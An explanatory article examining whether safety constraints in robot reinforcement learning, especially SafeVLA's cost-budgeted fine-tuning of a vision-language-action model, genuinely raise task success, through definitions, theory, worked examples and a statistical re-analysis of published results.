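# Claims that adding safety constraints raises robot task success

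## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A safety constraint limits how much a robot may do something its designers define as unsafe, such as bumping into furniture or knocking a glass off a table. Several research groups have reported that the same robot finishes its task more often with such a limit than without one. In the best-known case, *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported 83.58% less safety cost and 3.85% more task success than the strongest earlier method that trained for task success alone.

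Most work on safe robot learning suggests that safety constraints should lower task success. A robot that must keep clear of obstacles gives up shortcuts, and it tries fewer things while learning. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) uses the common name for this, the "safety-performance tradeoff", and reports that putting more weight on safety reduced both failures and task performance for every learning algorithm tested. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) derives a mathematical version, in which stricter safety thresholds bring fewer violations but more lost reward. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that on the harder tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks with hazards, several existing methods became safer by giving up reward, and their rewards were very low, mostly below zero. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations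 in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) assumes the tradeoff in its evaluation, ranking algorithms by the safety they gain per unit of reward they lose.

When safety and task success rise together, the result needs explaining, and the explanation depends largely on which measures rose and what the researchers compared them with.

### Robot policies and how they learn

A policy is the function that picks a robot's next action from what the robot has observed so far. In a vision-language-action (VLA) model, the policy is a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "find a bed", and outputs robot actions directly. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) excludes systems in which a language model only chooses among ready-made skills. It treats RT-1, a model that learned from 130,000 recorded episodes covering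 700 tasks, as central to the field's history. RT-1's successor, RT-2, started from a network already trained on images and text from the internet, and most later VLA models follow that design.

VLA models usually learn by imitation first. A person with a remote control, or a planning program in a simulator, performs the task many times, and training adjusts the network until its actions match the recorded ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) states the objective as minimizing the average discrepancy between predicted and expert actions. The method is simple and it scales, but it has a known weakness, which *VLA-RFT* (2025) describes as compounding errors. A small mistake puts the robot in a situation the demonstrations didn't cover, where its next action is less accurate, and the errors keep growing.

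Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning addresses this weakness by letting the model practise. The robot attempts the task, nearly always in simulation, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more likely. *FLaRe* (Hu, Hendrix and colleagues, 2024) uses a very simple reward of one if the robot has carried out the instruction and zero otherwise. This reward does not depend on how the robot completed the task, so a robot that scrapes along three walls on its way to the bed still receives a reward of one.

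Constrained fine-tuning is the same kind of practice under a limit on unsafe behavior.

### Episodes, success and percentages

An episode is one attempt at one task. The simulator places the robot in a scene with an instruction and lets it act until it signals that it has finished or reaches the step limit, the maximum number of actions it may take. A success check, a short program with access to the simulator, then tests whether the robot reached the goal. In the navigation tests in *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026), the robot must stop within 3 meters of its destination, measured along a path it could travel, and an episode that runs to 500 actions is a failure. SafeVLA's tests allow 600 steps. Because of the step limit, a robot that spends its steps pushing against a door frame can fail a task even though the success check doesn't test for collisions.

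Most checks look only at the goal. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, give the example of a robot that must put a coffee can on a plate while a bottle is standing on the can. The robot grabs the can, the bottle falls, the can reaches the plate, and the episode counts as a success. To catch such cases they record two facts about each episode i: S_i is 1 if the robot achieved the goal, and V_i is 1 if it violated the safety condition. Over N episodes,

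task success rate = (1/N) Σ S_i

safe success rate = (1/N) Σ S_i (1 − V_i)

The task success rate counts every completed task. The safe success rate counts only those completed without a violation, so it can never be higher. Across the four policies that Luo and colleagues tested, task success was 33.74% and safe success was 9.84%. Their tasks deliberately offer an unsafe way to reach the goal, which widens the gap between the two rates, but the gap also appears on ordinary benchmarks. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) lists fifteen policies that complete more than 90% of their tabletop tasks and still behave unsafely in 18 to 28% of episodes. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) also splits failures by whether a violation occurred, which separates a robot that stands still from one that fails and breaks something.

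Safe success can rise while task success stays the same, if the robot completes the same tasks with fewer safety violations. That is expected of a robot that has learned to avoid collisions. The surprising claim is that safety constraints also raise task success. The choice between the two measures can change which method ranks higher.

Gains in task success can be given in percentage points, the difference between two rates, or as a relative change, that difference divided by the starting rate. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AEGIS, a safety layer that checks and changes a trained policy's actions at run time, without retraining the policy. With the layer, task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, a gain of 9.7 percentage points or a relative gain of 16.8%. The paper's summary gives this as "nearly 10%", meaning points. SafeVLA's 3.85% is a relative figure, and its average gain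 in points is about 3, so the 3.85% cannot be compared directly with the "nearly 10%".

### Cost, budget and multiplier

To train against unsafe behavior, the designers have to turn it into a number. In SafeVLA, each violation adds a cost of 1 at the step where it occurs, or at the last step of the sequence if the violation takes several steps to unfold. The cumulative cost of an episode is the sum over all steps t and all types of violation k:

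cumulative cost = Σ_t Σ_k c_k(s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the state of the scene and a_t is the robot's action. The sum does not account for severity. A robot that bumps the same door ten times can add 10 to the sum, while one that knocks over a single vase may add 1. Zhang and colleagues chose this all-or-nothing scoring for clarity, reasoning that severity depends heavily on where the robot is working.

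The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) describes as a standard way to put safety requirements into a control problem. The task is to find the policy π that solves

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C the expected cumulative cost, and b the cost budget. (The formal definition usually discounts later steps slightly, while test results report the plain sum.) Because J_C is an average over episodes, the budget does not forbid collisions. It permits some, and a policy may stay within it while running up a large cost in a few bad episodes. SafeVLA's budget was 20% of the cost at which the unconstrained method had settled.

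The common way to solve the problem is to fold cost into the objective and let training find the exchange rate. The algorithm maximizes J_R − λJ_C, where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the weight on cost, and it updates that weight as training goes on:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − b))

The constant α sets how fast the weight λ changes. SafeVLA starts λ at 0.001 and uses α = 0.035, and its budget for the object-finding task is about 2.3. If the robot's average cost early in training is 12.3, which is 10 over budget, the new weight is 0.001 + 0.035 × 10 = 0.351, so each unit of cost now cancels about a third of a unit of reward. If the average later drops to 1.3, one unit under budget, the weight falls to 0.316. λ has a floor at zero because a negative weight would reward the robot for collisions. If the policy stays under budget long enough, λ reaches zero and the algorithm goes back to maximizing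 reward alone.

A cruder alternative is a fixed penalty, where the designer subtracts a constant amount from the reward for each violation, with no budget and no adjustment. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot arms inside a learned video simulator, argues that the outcome then depends on a hand-picked weight, and that a policy can still break the limit if it earns enough reward to offset the penalties.

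### Three comparisons behind one claim

"Safety raised success" can mean that constrained training beat unconstrained training, that a policy with a run-time safety layer beat the same policy without it, or that a safety-trained model beat the model it started from. People often confuse these claims, though they support different conclusions.

SafeVLA's headline figures compare its constrained training with FLaRe, an unconstrained method that fine-tunes the same imitation-trained model. In a matched comparison, the two policies share their starting model, data, training steps, tuning effort and test episodes, so any remaining difference is due to the constraint or to chance. If one policy received more training or more careful tuning, the difference may have nothing to do with the constraint.

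A test of a run-time layer avoids that problem because the underlying policy is identical with and without the layer. Pham and colleagues, for example, ran their navigation policies with and without a collision guard on the same episodes, in the same order and with the same random seed. But a layer usually adds more than a veto on unsafe actions. AEGIS uses a separate vision-language model to identify the object most in the way and an extra depth camera to locate it. The navigation guard reads depth all around the robot and, after blocking a step, turns the robot toward open space. If success rises, the whole package helped that policy on those tasks. The result does not show how much of the gain came from the veto and how much from better perception, or whether training under a cost budget would have helped.

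Comparing a safety-trained model with its own starting point is the weakest evidence for the claim, because further training alone can produce large gains. Hu, Hendrix and colleagues trained FLaRe without a safety constraint and still raised the starting model's success rate from 55.0% to 85.0% at finding objects and from 14.0% to 66.9% at fetching them. If a constrained model improved as much, the extra training might account for the whole gain. Sometimes researchers also change other things. In *Fly as Instructed* (2026), a drone policy went from reaching 54.5% of its goals to reaching 83.7% after the addition of a safety adaptation and a module for working through instructions in order, so the rise reflects the combined effect of both.

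One experiment contains all three comparisons. *SafeDojo* starts every method from the same model, which had learned by imitating collision-free demonstrations, and tests them on SafeLIBERO, a set of robot-arm tasks with obstacles in the workspace. These are the averages for the level with obstacles placed near the target object:

| Policy | Task success (%) | Safe success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.12 | 39.00 |
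| After RL on reward alone | 54.12 | 39.88 |
| After RL under a cost budget (SafeVLA's method) | 54.25 | 45.00 |
| Starting model with the AEGIS layer | 32.38 | 28.50 |

Training with the constraint raised the starting model's task success by 2.13 points, while reward-only training raised it by 2.00. The difference of 0.13 points is a single episode if the test used the benchmark's full 800 at this level. The constraint had a much larger effect on safe success, where the constrained model led the reward-only model by 5.12 points. Adding the AEGIS layer to the starting model lowered task success by almost 20 points, although the same layer had raised it by 9.7 points when Hu, Liu and colleagues added it to a different policy.

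These numbers are not conclusive, because *SafeDojo* presents a rival method and tests SafeVLA and AEGIS as baselines outside the settings their developers chose. A starting model trained only to imitate collision-free demonstrations may also leave less for a constraint to correct. Still, someone who compared only the constrained model with its starting model would have attributed all 2.13 points to safety.

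## What a constraint can and cannot do to success in theory

A safety constraint takes options away from a learner, so it cannot improve the best result the learner could achieve. This is the main theoretical reason to doubt that safety constraints raise task success. But the proof depends on conditions that robot experiments rarely meet, so adding a constraint can still raise measured success.

### The best safe policy cannot beat the best policy

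Let Π be the set of all policies that a given robot could run, and let S(π) be the probability that policy π completes the task. A safety constraint picks out the policies whose expected cost stays within the budget b:

Π_C = {π in Π : J_C(π) ≤ b}

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced a standard algorithm for CMDPs, defines the allowed policies this way, and Zhang and colleagues use the same definition in SafeVLA. Now take the most successful policy in Π_C. It also belongs to Π, so the most successful policy in Π does at least as well:

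max S(π) over Π_C ≤ max S(π) over Π

The argument applies to any robot, task or type of cost. It also shows that tightening the budget cannot raise the best success rate, because every policy that meets a strict budget also meets a looser one.

A constraint doesn't lower the highest achievable success rate when one of the most successful policies is already safe. A robot in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) comes close to this case. When the researchers removed all its soft constraints, it followed its target positions about as well as before, but the share of time with excessive knee torque rose from 0.006% to 13.92%. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that an unconstrained learner performed better by breaking the constraints in one version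 of simulated air hockey and in a drone-tracking task. In other tasks, the best policy was already safe.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that training behind a perfect safety filter does not reduce long-run performance compared with the best policy that never violates safety. A perfect filter overrides an action only if the action could take the robot to a state from which it can no longer guarantee safety. A policy that is free to violate safety may still perform better, so the theorem does not show that requiring safety leaves the best achievable performance unchanged.

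The inequality is about the best policies that exist, while experiments compare the policies that training happened to produce. The inequality applies to an experiment only if both policies come from the same class, with the same inputs and the same range of possible behavior. Training must also maximize success itself, not a substitute for it, and must find the best policy both with and without the constraint. The test conditions must match the training conditions.

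### An example with two routes

Suppose a robot has to reach a bed in another room by one of two routes. The direct route runs through a cluttered hallway, where the robot collides in 30% of episodes, and each collision makes the task fail with probability q. On the careful route it never collides, but it runs out of steps in 10% of episodes.

success on the direct route = 1 − 0.3q

success on the careful route = 0.9

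Forcing the robot onto the careful route raises success only if 1 − 0.3q is below 0.9, which means q must be above 1/3.

| Chance that a collision causes failure (q) | Direct route, task success (%) | Careful route, task success (%) | Effect of forcing the careful route (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| 1/3 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 76 | 90 | +14 |

Unlike task success, safe success on the direct route does not depend on q. It is always 70%, because 30% of episodes contain a collision. The careful route therefore raises safe success by 20 points for every value of q, even at q = 0, where the constraint lowers task success by 10 points.

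The value of q depends on the simulator as well as the robot. It is near zero if the robot can bump a chair and drive on, and near one if contact leaves it stuck. Researchers have varied this setting in tests of navigation robots.

The 14-point gain at q = 0.8 is consistent with the inequality, because an ideal unconstrained learner would choose the careful route anyway and succeed in 90% of episodes with or without the constraint. At q = 0 it would choose the direct route, and the constraint would lower its success rate by 10 points. A real gain of 14 points would therefore mean that the unconstrained learner had learned the worse route.

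A cost budget is milder than a ban. If each collision adds a cost of 1, the direct route has an average cost of 0.3 per episode, and SafeVLA's 20% rule would give a budget of 0.06. The robot could then take the direct route in one of every five episodes. At q = 0, its best success rate would be 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 90 = 92%, a loss of 8 points instead of the 10 lost under a ban.

### Training that stops short of the optimum

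Call the shortfall the distance between the success rate that training reached and the best rate available under the same rules. Then

measured gain = (unconstrained shortfall − constrained shortfall) − (best unconstrained success − best constrained success)

The second bracket is never negative. All else equal, a constraint raises success only if it shrinks the shortfall by more than it lowers the ceiling.

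Shortfalls can be very large. On the fetching task, Hu and colleagues measured 66.9% success for FLaRe but only 2.9% and 0.0% for two earlier fine-tuning methods, which used the same reward and twice as many training steps. Removing any one of FLaRe's four stabilizing choices, such as its small learning rate, reduced success to zero. Since training details can matter this much, a constraint could plausibly matter too.

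In the two-route example, a half-trained robot might be so clumsy on the careful route that it runs out of steps half the time. At q = 0.8, the direct route then looks better, with 76% success against 50%. Training therefore favors the direct route, and the robot may never practice the careful one enough to learn that it could succeed there 90% of the time. A penalty for collisions would keep the robot practicing the careful route.

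Oh and colleagues observed something similar with a simulated car that earns reward for driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. Every method got the same number of training steps and five random seeds. Training with a filter that simulates the consequences of each action converged much faster than ordinary training with soft actor-critic, a standard RL algorithm, and ended with a clearly higher total reward. Their likely explanation is that an unfiltered learner driving fast keeps hitting the wall, which ends the episode, while the filtered learner spends that time on useful driving. In a second task, where the car drives to a goal and the shortest path often misses the obstacles anyway, the filter sped up training less and the final rewards were about the same. Both results are for total reward, which includes credit for speed or progress, so they do not directly show a higher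 success rate.

Constrained training can also fall further short than unconstrained training. In the car's goal task, the algorithm from *Constrained Policy Optimization* earned much less reward than the other methods within the shared training budget, but matched them when Oh and colleagues let it run until it converged. Stopping at the shared budget would have made the effect of slow learning look like a loss caused by the constraint. *SB-TRPO* reports that PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that FLaRe uses, often ended up with low reward, poor safety or both.

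### A reward that overvalues speed

With an all-or-nothing reward like FLaRe's, a robot's expected total reward equals its probability of success. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) prove this for a broad class of goals in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*. Hu and colleagues also equate the two when they define FLaRe's objective.

In training, however, both FLaRe and SafeVLA use a discount factor of 0.99, which multiplies a reward by 0.99 for every step the robot takes to reach it. At the start of an episode, a success at step 100 is therefore worth 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, and a success at step 300 is worth 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. FLaRe's fetching episodes last 258 steps on average, so 300 steps is a normal length for such tasks. Under this objective, a policy that succeeds at step 100 in only 14% of episodes scores slightly higher than one that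 always succeeds at step 300.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem on when discounting can favor a less successful policy. The paper's experiments concern language models, but the theorem covers any task with a step limit, a final reward of one or zero, and a finite set of policies. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, the policy that scores highest under discounting is the quickest of the most successful ones. If the factor is lower, a quicker but less successful policy can score higher.

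How close is close enough depends on the task. Suppose the direct route takes 100 steps and the careful route 300, with q = 0.8. The discounted values are

direct: 0.76 × 0.99^100 ≈ 0.28

careful: 0.90 × 0.99^300 ≈ 0.04

A perfect learner with this objective takes the direct route and succeeds 76% of the time. A constraint that rules out that route raises success to 90%, even though the learner optimizes perfectly in both cases. Without the constraint, the learner would take the careful route only if the discount factor were above about 0.9992.

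Researchers have a practical reason not to set the discount factor to 1. In *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022), lower discount factors improved final performance in every domain, even though the goal was to maximize total undiscounted reward. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020), Zhang, Laroche and colleagues tried five values from 0.95 to 1 with PPO on simulated robots. The best value was always below 1, and a value of 1 usually made performance worse.

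The same work gives a reason not to take the 0.05 too literally. PPO has two parts, a policy and a critic that estimates future reward. Standard implementations discount the critic's estimates but don't give later steps less weight in the policy update. A robot at step 290 with the bed in front of it therefore still learns from a nearly full reward. The bias remains at a fork in the route, where the critic's estimates discount the reward over 100 remaining steps on one branch and 300 on the other. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues describe what these implementations optimize overall as an open problem.

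An experiment by Hu and colleagues gives some evidence of how much pressure for speed reduces success in practice. They added a small penalty per step, which acts much like discounting, to FLaRe. Fetching episodes fell from 258 to 223 steps, and success fell from 66.9% to 65.7%. The 1.2-point drop is small and could be chance. The policy had also already trained with a discount, so the experiment measures only the effect of extra pressure and does not show how much the discount itself had lowered success.

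A collision penalty can work against this bias by making fast, risky routes less attractive. It can also make the bias worse if the safest behavior is to finish quickly and spend less time near obstacles. In reward-shaping theory, some extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged, but a collision penalty is generally not one of them.

### Test homes that differ from training homes

SafeVLA splits its simulated houses into training and test sets at a ratio of ten to one, so the robot is tested in houses it has never seen. This is good practice, but it means that the inequality applies to the training houses, while the reported success rates come from the test houses.

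Suppose furniture in the training houses is light, so that q = 0.2. The direct route then succeeds 94% of the time and the careful route 90%, so an ideal learner correctly prefers the direct route. If the test houses have heavier furniture and q = 0.8, that learner's success falls to 76%, while a constrained learner stays at 90%. The constraint therefore lowers success by 4 percentage points in training and raises it by 14 in the test.

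The constrained learner could just as easily do worse. If the test houses were larger and the careful route ran out of steps in 30% of episodes, its success rate would be 70%. With light furniture, the constrained learner would then trail the unconstrained one by 24 points. A constraint helps a policy generalize only if it discourages behavior that fails in new houses. Testing both policies in training houses as well as new ones would show whether the constraint had helped them generalize.

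### Safety layers that bring in new information

A policy can only react to its inputs. If a run-time safety layer has a depth camera that the policy lacks, the two together can behave in ways that no policy in the original class could, so the inequality no longer applies to them. In the two-route example, suppose a depth camera cuts collisions on the direct route from 30% of episodes to 5%. At q = 0.8, success becomes 1 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 96%, which is higher than with either of the original options.

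The extra information can also come from a simulator instead of a sensor. In the car experiment by Oh and colleagues, the best filter runs the simulator forward at every step to see where an action leads. They also tested a filter that uses a learned estimate of safety and does not look ahead. On the circle task, its final reward was about the same as with ordinary training, so the best filter's gain may come more from looking ahead than from the safety rule itself.

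Magliano and colleagues supply their safety layer with equations for the robot's motion and formulas for the constraints. On their hardest task, air hockey with a full robot arm, the unconstrained learner lacked this information and failed to learn at all. The benefit was large, but an unconstrained learner given the same equations in some other form might also have learned the task.

New information helps only if it is accurate. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that a safety layer protects only as well as its rules describe the scene. A layer that misjudges the position of an obstacle can block the only path to the goal and lower the success rate. A fair test of the constraint itself gives the unconstrained policy the same sensors and models. Both policies then belong to the same enlarged class, and the best constrained policy in that class can again do no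 better than the best unconstrained one.

### What a measured gain can consist of

A reported rise in task success can have several causes at once. Unequal training, differences in scoring, and chance can produce a rise even if the constraint doesn't help the robot complete its task.

- Better search: the constraint steers training away from unproductive behavior, so the policy ends closer to the best one available. Such a gain should shrink if both policies train for much longer and the unconstrained one catches up.
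- Reward mismatch: the training reward favors something other than success, such as speed, and the cost happens to correct it. Training both policies with a discount factor closer to 1 would test for this, if training stays stable.
- Better generalization: the constrained policy does no better in the training scenes but copes better with new ones.
- Added information: a safety layer brings sensors, models or rules that the unconstrained policy never had.
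- Unequal training: the constrained policy received more steps, better data or more careful tuning.
- Scoring: the success check counts a collision as a failure, so fewer collisions mean more successes by definition.
- Chance: if two policies both have a true success rate of 85%, separate tests of 200 episodes will put them 3.5 points or more apart about a third of the time.

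## The SafeVLA result

Zhang and colleagues presented SafeVLA at NeurIPS 2025. Their robot commits far fewer safety violations than one fine-tuned only for task success, and the difference is much too large to be chance. Its success rate is also about 3 percentage points higher, but a gain that small could be chance in their test. Another group later found a larger gain but did not establish its cause.

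### How SafeVLA trains the robot

SafeVLA starts from SPOC, a VLA model trained to imitate millions of frames of expert demonstrations in simulated houses. SPOC receives a written instruction and images from two color cameras, one facing the direction the robot drives and the other facing its arm. It considers up to 100 earlier steps and picks one of 20 actions, such as driving 20 cm, turning 6 or 30 degrees, moving the arm 2 or 10 cm, or grasping. It receives no touch data, so it can detect that the robot is pushing against something only from the images.

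Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Safety-CHORES, which adds safety costs to three existing household tasks. In object finding, the robot drives to a named object. In picking up, it grasps an object that is already in view. Fetching combines the two. The simulator adds cost for five kinds of violation:

- Corner: the robot drives into a confined space and gets stuck or keeps colliding.
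- Blind spot: it hits something that it saw earlier but that is now out of view.
- Fragile collection: while handling one object, it knocks over or shifts others packed closely around it.
- Critical point: it disturbs an object in an unstable position, such as a knife balanced on the edge of a table. To find these objects, the simulator gives each object a tiny push and notes which ones move.
- Dangerous equipment: it touches something hazardous in itself, such as a lit stove or a gas canister.

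A robot can violate a safety constraint and still succeed at its task. Zhang and colleagues give an example on their project page, where a baseline robot has to find and hold a bowl. It pushes a cooler, scatters billiard balls across the floor and repeatedly hits a drawer with its arm, but it still completes the task.

FLaRe also starts from SPOC. SafeVLA keeps FLaRe's all-or-nothing reward and adds the Lagrange multiplier λ and a cost budget. On object finding, FLaRe's cost settled at about 11.6 per episode, and SafeVLA's budget is 20% of that, or 2.3. Zhang and colleagues prefer a relative budget because any absolute number would be arbitrary.

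SafeVLA also rescales the two parts of its objective so that their weights add up to one:

weight on reward = 1 / (1 + λ)

weight on cost = λ / (1 + λ)

At λ = 0.5, reward gets two-thirds of the weight and cost gets one-third. FLaRe gives reward the full weight throughout, so the two methods also differ in how strongly reward affects each update.

During training on object finding, the average cost usually fell below the budget within about a million steps and stayed there. Success rose quickly over the same million steps and slowly afterwards. This is weak evidence that the safety constraint raised success, because fine-tuning on reward alone also raises SPOC's success by a wide margin.

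### The reported scores

| Task | Test scenes | SafeVLA success (%) | FLaRe success (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object finding | 200 | 86.5 | 82.2 | 4.3 |
| Picking up | 171 | 92.8 | 91.2 | 1.6 |
| Fetching | 172 | 63.7 | 60.5 | 3.2 |

On object finding, FLaRe's average cost per episode was 12.36 and SafeVLA's was 1.85. SafeVLA averaged 0.37 on picking up objects and 8.98 on fetching them. The worst episodes improved most. SafeVLA had no episode with a cost above 10, and its highest cost was one thirty-fifth of FLaRe's.

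The average success rates are 81.0% and 78.0%, a gap of 3 percentage points. The "+3.85%" is the relative increase (81 / 78 = 1.0385).

Zhang and colleagues mostly describe this result modestly, although in the abstract of an early version they wrote that SafeVLA outperforms the best existing method in both safety and task performance. In the later text, they refer to "maintained task performance" and summarize the result as a large safety improvement "while maintaining task performance (+3.85%)". On the project page, they describe the goal as adding safety constraints "without sacrificing performance". The data fit this weaker claim well, since the robot's success fell little or not at all with the constraint, but the claim that the constraint made the robot more successful needs more support.

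### Whether chance could explain the gap

Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error for these rates. The calculations below use their published rates and scene counts, but are not from the paper.

Multiplying each gap by its number of scenes gives about 9 extra successes on object finding, 3 on picking up and 5 or 6 on fetching. That makes about 17 in 543 episodes, or 3.1 points. The pooled success rates are 81.3% and 78.2%. If the two policies' results are independent, the uncertainty in the gap is

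standard error = √(0.813 × 0.187 / 543 + 0.782 × 0.218 / 543) ≈ 0.0244, or 2.44 points

95% interval = 3.1 ± 1.96 × 2.44 ≈ −1.7 to +7.9 points

So the test is compatible with anything from a drop in success of a point or two to a gain of almost 8 points. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about one test in five. The intervals for the separate tasks are wider: −2.8 to +11.4 points for object finding, −4.1 to +7.3 for picking up and −7.0 to +13.4 for fetching.

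A test with an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3.1 points, at the usual 5% threshold, would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.813 × 0.187 + 0.782 × 0.218) / 0.031² ≈ 2,600 episodes per policy

That is nearly five times as many as Zhang and colleagues list. The benchmark can generate millions of different scenes, which is more than enough for a test of this size.

These calculations assume the published scene counts are correct, but some of the published rates don't fit them. With 200 scenes, every success rate must be a multiple of 0.5%. SafeVLA's 86.5% is 173 out of 200, but no whole number of successes gives FLaRe's 82.2%. SafeVLA's 92.8% on picking up and 63.7% on fetching don't fit 171 and 172 scenes either. The other three rates do fit. Perhaps some episodes crashed and weren't counted, which would widen the interval, or some rates are averages over several runs, which would narrow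 it. The average costs suggest repeated testing, since FLaRe's appears as 12.01, 12.36 and 13.02 in different tables, and SafeVLA's as 1.77, 1.85 and 1.92.

The interval may also be too wide, because it treats the two sets of episodes as unrelated. The benchmark has a fixed list of houses and tasks, so both policies probably faced the same ones. A paired test would then count only the scenes where one policy succeeded and the other failed. If there were 75 such scenes, with SafeVLA succeeding in 46 and FLaRe in 29, the gap would still be 17 episodes and would just reach the usual threshold for significance. The same gap would fall short if the policies disagreed in more scenes, and they would disagree in about 160 if their results were unrelated. Zhang and colleagues publish only the totals, so the paired test would require the episode records.

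Zhang and colleagues report one success rate per method, with no spread across repeated training runs. Two training runs with identical settings but different random seeds can also end up with different success rates, so more test episodes would show how good these two networks are but not whether the constraint tends to produce better ones.

Tayal and Nambi (2026) give some idea of that spread in *ShieldVLA*. They trained their own safety method three times on the same benchmark, and the success rates had a standard deviation of 3 points on the navigation task and 4 on fetching, about the size of SafeVLA's average gain. However, each run was tested on 200 episodes, which alone produces a standard deviation of 3.3 to 3.5 points at these success rates. Much of the spread could therefore be test noise, and three runs are too few to separate it from real differences between trained networks.

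Tayal and Nambi also compared SafeVLA with unconstrained fine-tuning, using the same starting model and amount of training for both. SafeVLA's safe success rate was 59% on navigation, against 45% without a constraint, and 34% on fetching, against 15%. Gaps of 14 and 19 points are much larger than chance would produce in 200 episodes. They confirm that SafeVLA makes the robot safer, but safe success rates can't show whether it also completed more tasks.

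### A re-test by another group

The best outside evidence on task success comes from Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*. They were developing a run-time method for choosing safer actions, and as a baseline they ran two SafeVLA policies without it. They call these policies "task-optimized" and "safety-aligned".

| Task | Task-optimized, completed | Safety-aligned, completed | Gap (points) | Cost per episode | Steps per episode |
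|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object finding | 156 of 200 | 170 of 200 | 7.0 | 7.97 → 1.12 | 92 → 72 |
| Picking up | 143 of 160 | 148 of 160 | 3.1 | 1.66 → 0.40 | 42 → 45 |
| Fetching | 84 of 172 | 98 of 172 | 8.1 | 15.05 → 3.47 | 134 → 114 |

The safety-aligned policy completed 33 more tasks out of 532, a gap of 6.2 points. The same calculation as before gives a 95% interval of about +1.0 to +11.4, which excludes zero. This makes it harder to dismiss the original gap as luck in the choice of test episodes.

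The re-test does not show that the constraint caused the gap. Nguyen and colleagues do not say how the task-optimized policy was trained, so it may not be the FLaRe model from the original comparison, and the two policies may have had different amounts of training. They also tested only one network of each kind, so if the safety-aligned network came from a lucky training run, it would keep its advantage in every later test.

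The conditions evidently also differed from the original ones. Both policies succeeded less often at fetching than Zhang and colleagues reported, and the safety-aligned policy's cost on fetching was 3.47, compared with the reported 8.98. Fetching episodes averaged 114 to 134 steps, about half the 258 that Hu and colleagues measured for FLaRe.

In both tests, picking up shows the smallest gap. The robot also drives least and collects the least cost on this task, so a link between collisions and failures would predict the small gap. But picking up is also the easiest task, with the fewest failures left to remove. In the re-test, the safety-aligned policy had 32% fewer failures on object finding and 29% fewer on picking up, but only 16% fewer on fetching, the task with the highest cost.

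### Stricter budgets and other multiplier methods

If limiting violations raises success, it is natural to expect a stricter limit to raise it further. Zhang and colleagues varied the budget on object finding:

| Budget, as a share of FLaRe's cost | Task success (%) | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No budget (FLaRe) | 82.2 | 12.36 |
| 50% | 86.8 | 5.91 |
| 20% | 86.5 | 1.85 |
| 10% | 82.2 | 1.16 |

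The budget clearly controls safety cost. Success rates at the 50% and 20% budgets differ by less than one episode in 200. At the 10% budget, success is 4.3 points lower than at 20%, which puts it level with FLaRe. Zhang and colleagues describe the gap between the 20% and 10% budgets as a possible slight effect of an overly strict budget, and the equally large gap between the 20% budget and FLaRe deserves the same caution.

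Chance could explain the whole pattern. If all four policies were equally good and each ran 200 episodes, their success rates would be at least this uneven about 40% of the time.

If the pattern is real, one explanation may be that a loose budget is enough to stop the most wasteful behavior, such as pushing against a wall for a hundred steps, and that this behavior is what makes tasks fail. Between the 50% and 20% budgets, cost fell by another 4 units per episode with no change in success, so most of the violations eliminated there were apparently not causing failures. At 10%, the robot may have had to avoid narrow passages that it needed to use. Enforcing a strict budget also requires the multiplier to stay higher, which leaves less weight on reward for the same number of training steps. These explanations are plausible, but no experiment in the paper distinguishes between them.

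Zhang and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty and two other ways of adjusting the multiplier. The PID-Lagrangian method adjusts it according to how far the cost exceeds its limit, how long it has done so, and whether it is rising or falling. The augmented Lagrangian method adds a penalty that grows faster than the excess.

| Method | Object finding (%) | Picking up (%) | Fetching (%) | Average (%) |
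|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe, no constraint | 82.2 | 91.2 | 60.5 | 78.0 |
| SafeVLA, standard multiplier | 86.5 | 92.8 | 63.7 | 81.0 |
| SafeVLA, augmented Lagrangian | 84.9 | 92.8 | 67.3 | 81.7 |
| SafeVLA, PID-Lagrangian | 85.9 | 86.2 | 63.5 | 78.5 |

Eight of the nine constrained results are higher than FLaRe's on the same task. This is the paper's strongest evidence for the gain, but all nine comparisons use the same three FLaRe scores, so they are not independent. If FLaRe happened to score a few points low, every constrained method would look better. Pooling the three constrained methods gives an average gain of 2.5 points over FLaRe, with a 95% interval of about −1.5 to +6.5. This interval is only a little narrower than the one for SafeVLA alone, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from FLaRe's single set of episodes.

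The choice of multiplier method also mattered about as much as having a constraint at all. The averages for the three methods span 3.1 points. With the PID version, almost none of the gain remains, and success at picking up is 5 points below FLaRe's, even though the safety cost there was only 2.27 per episode. Someone who tried only that version would have concluded that the constraint left task success unchanged.

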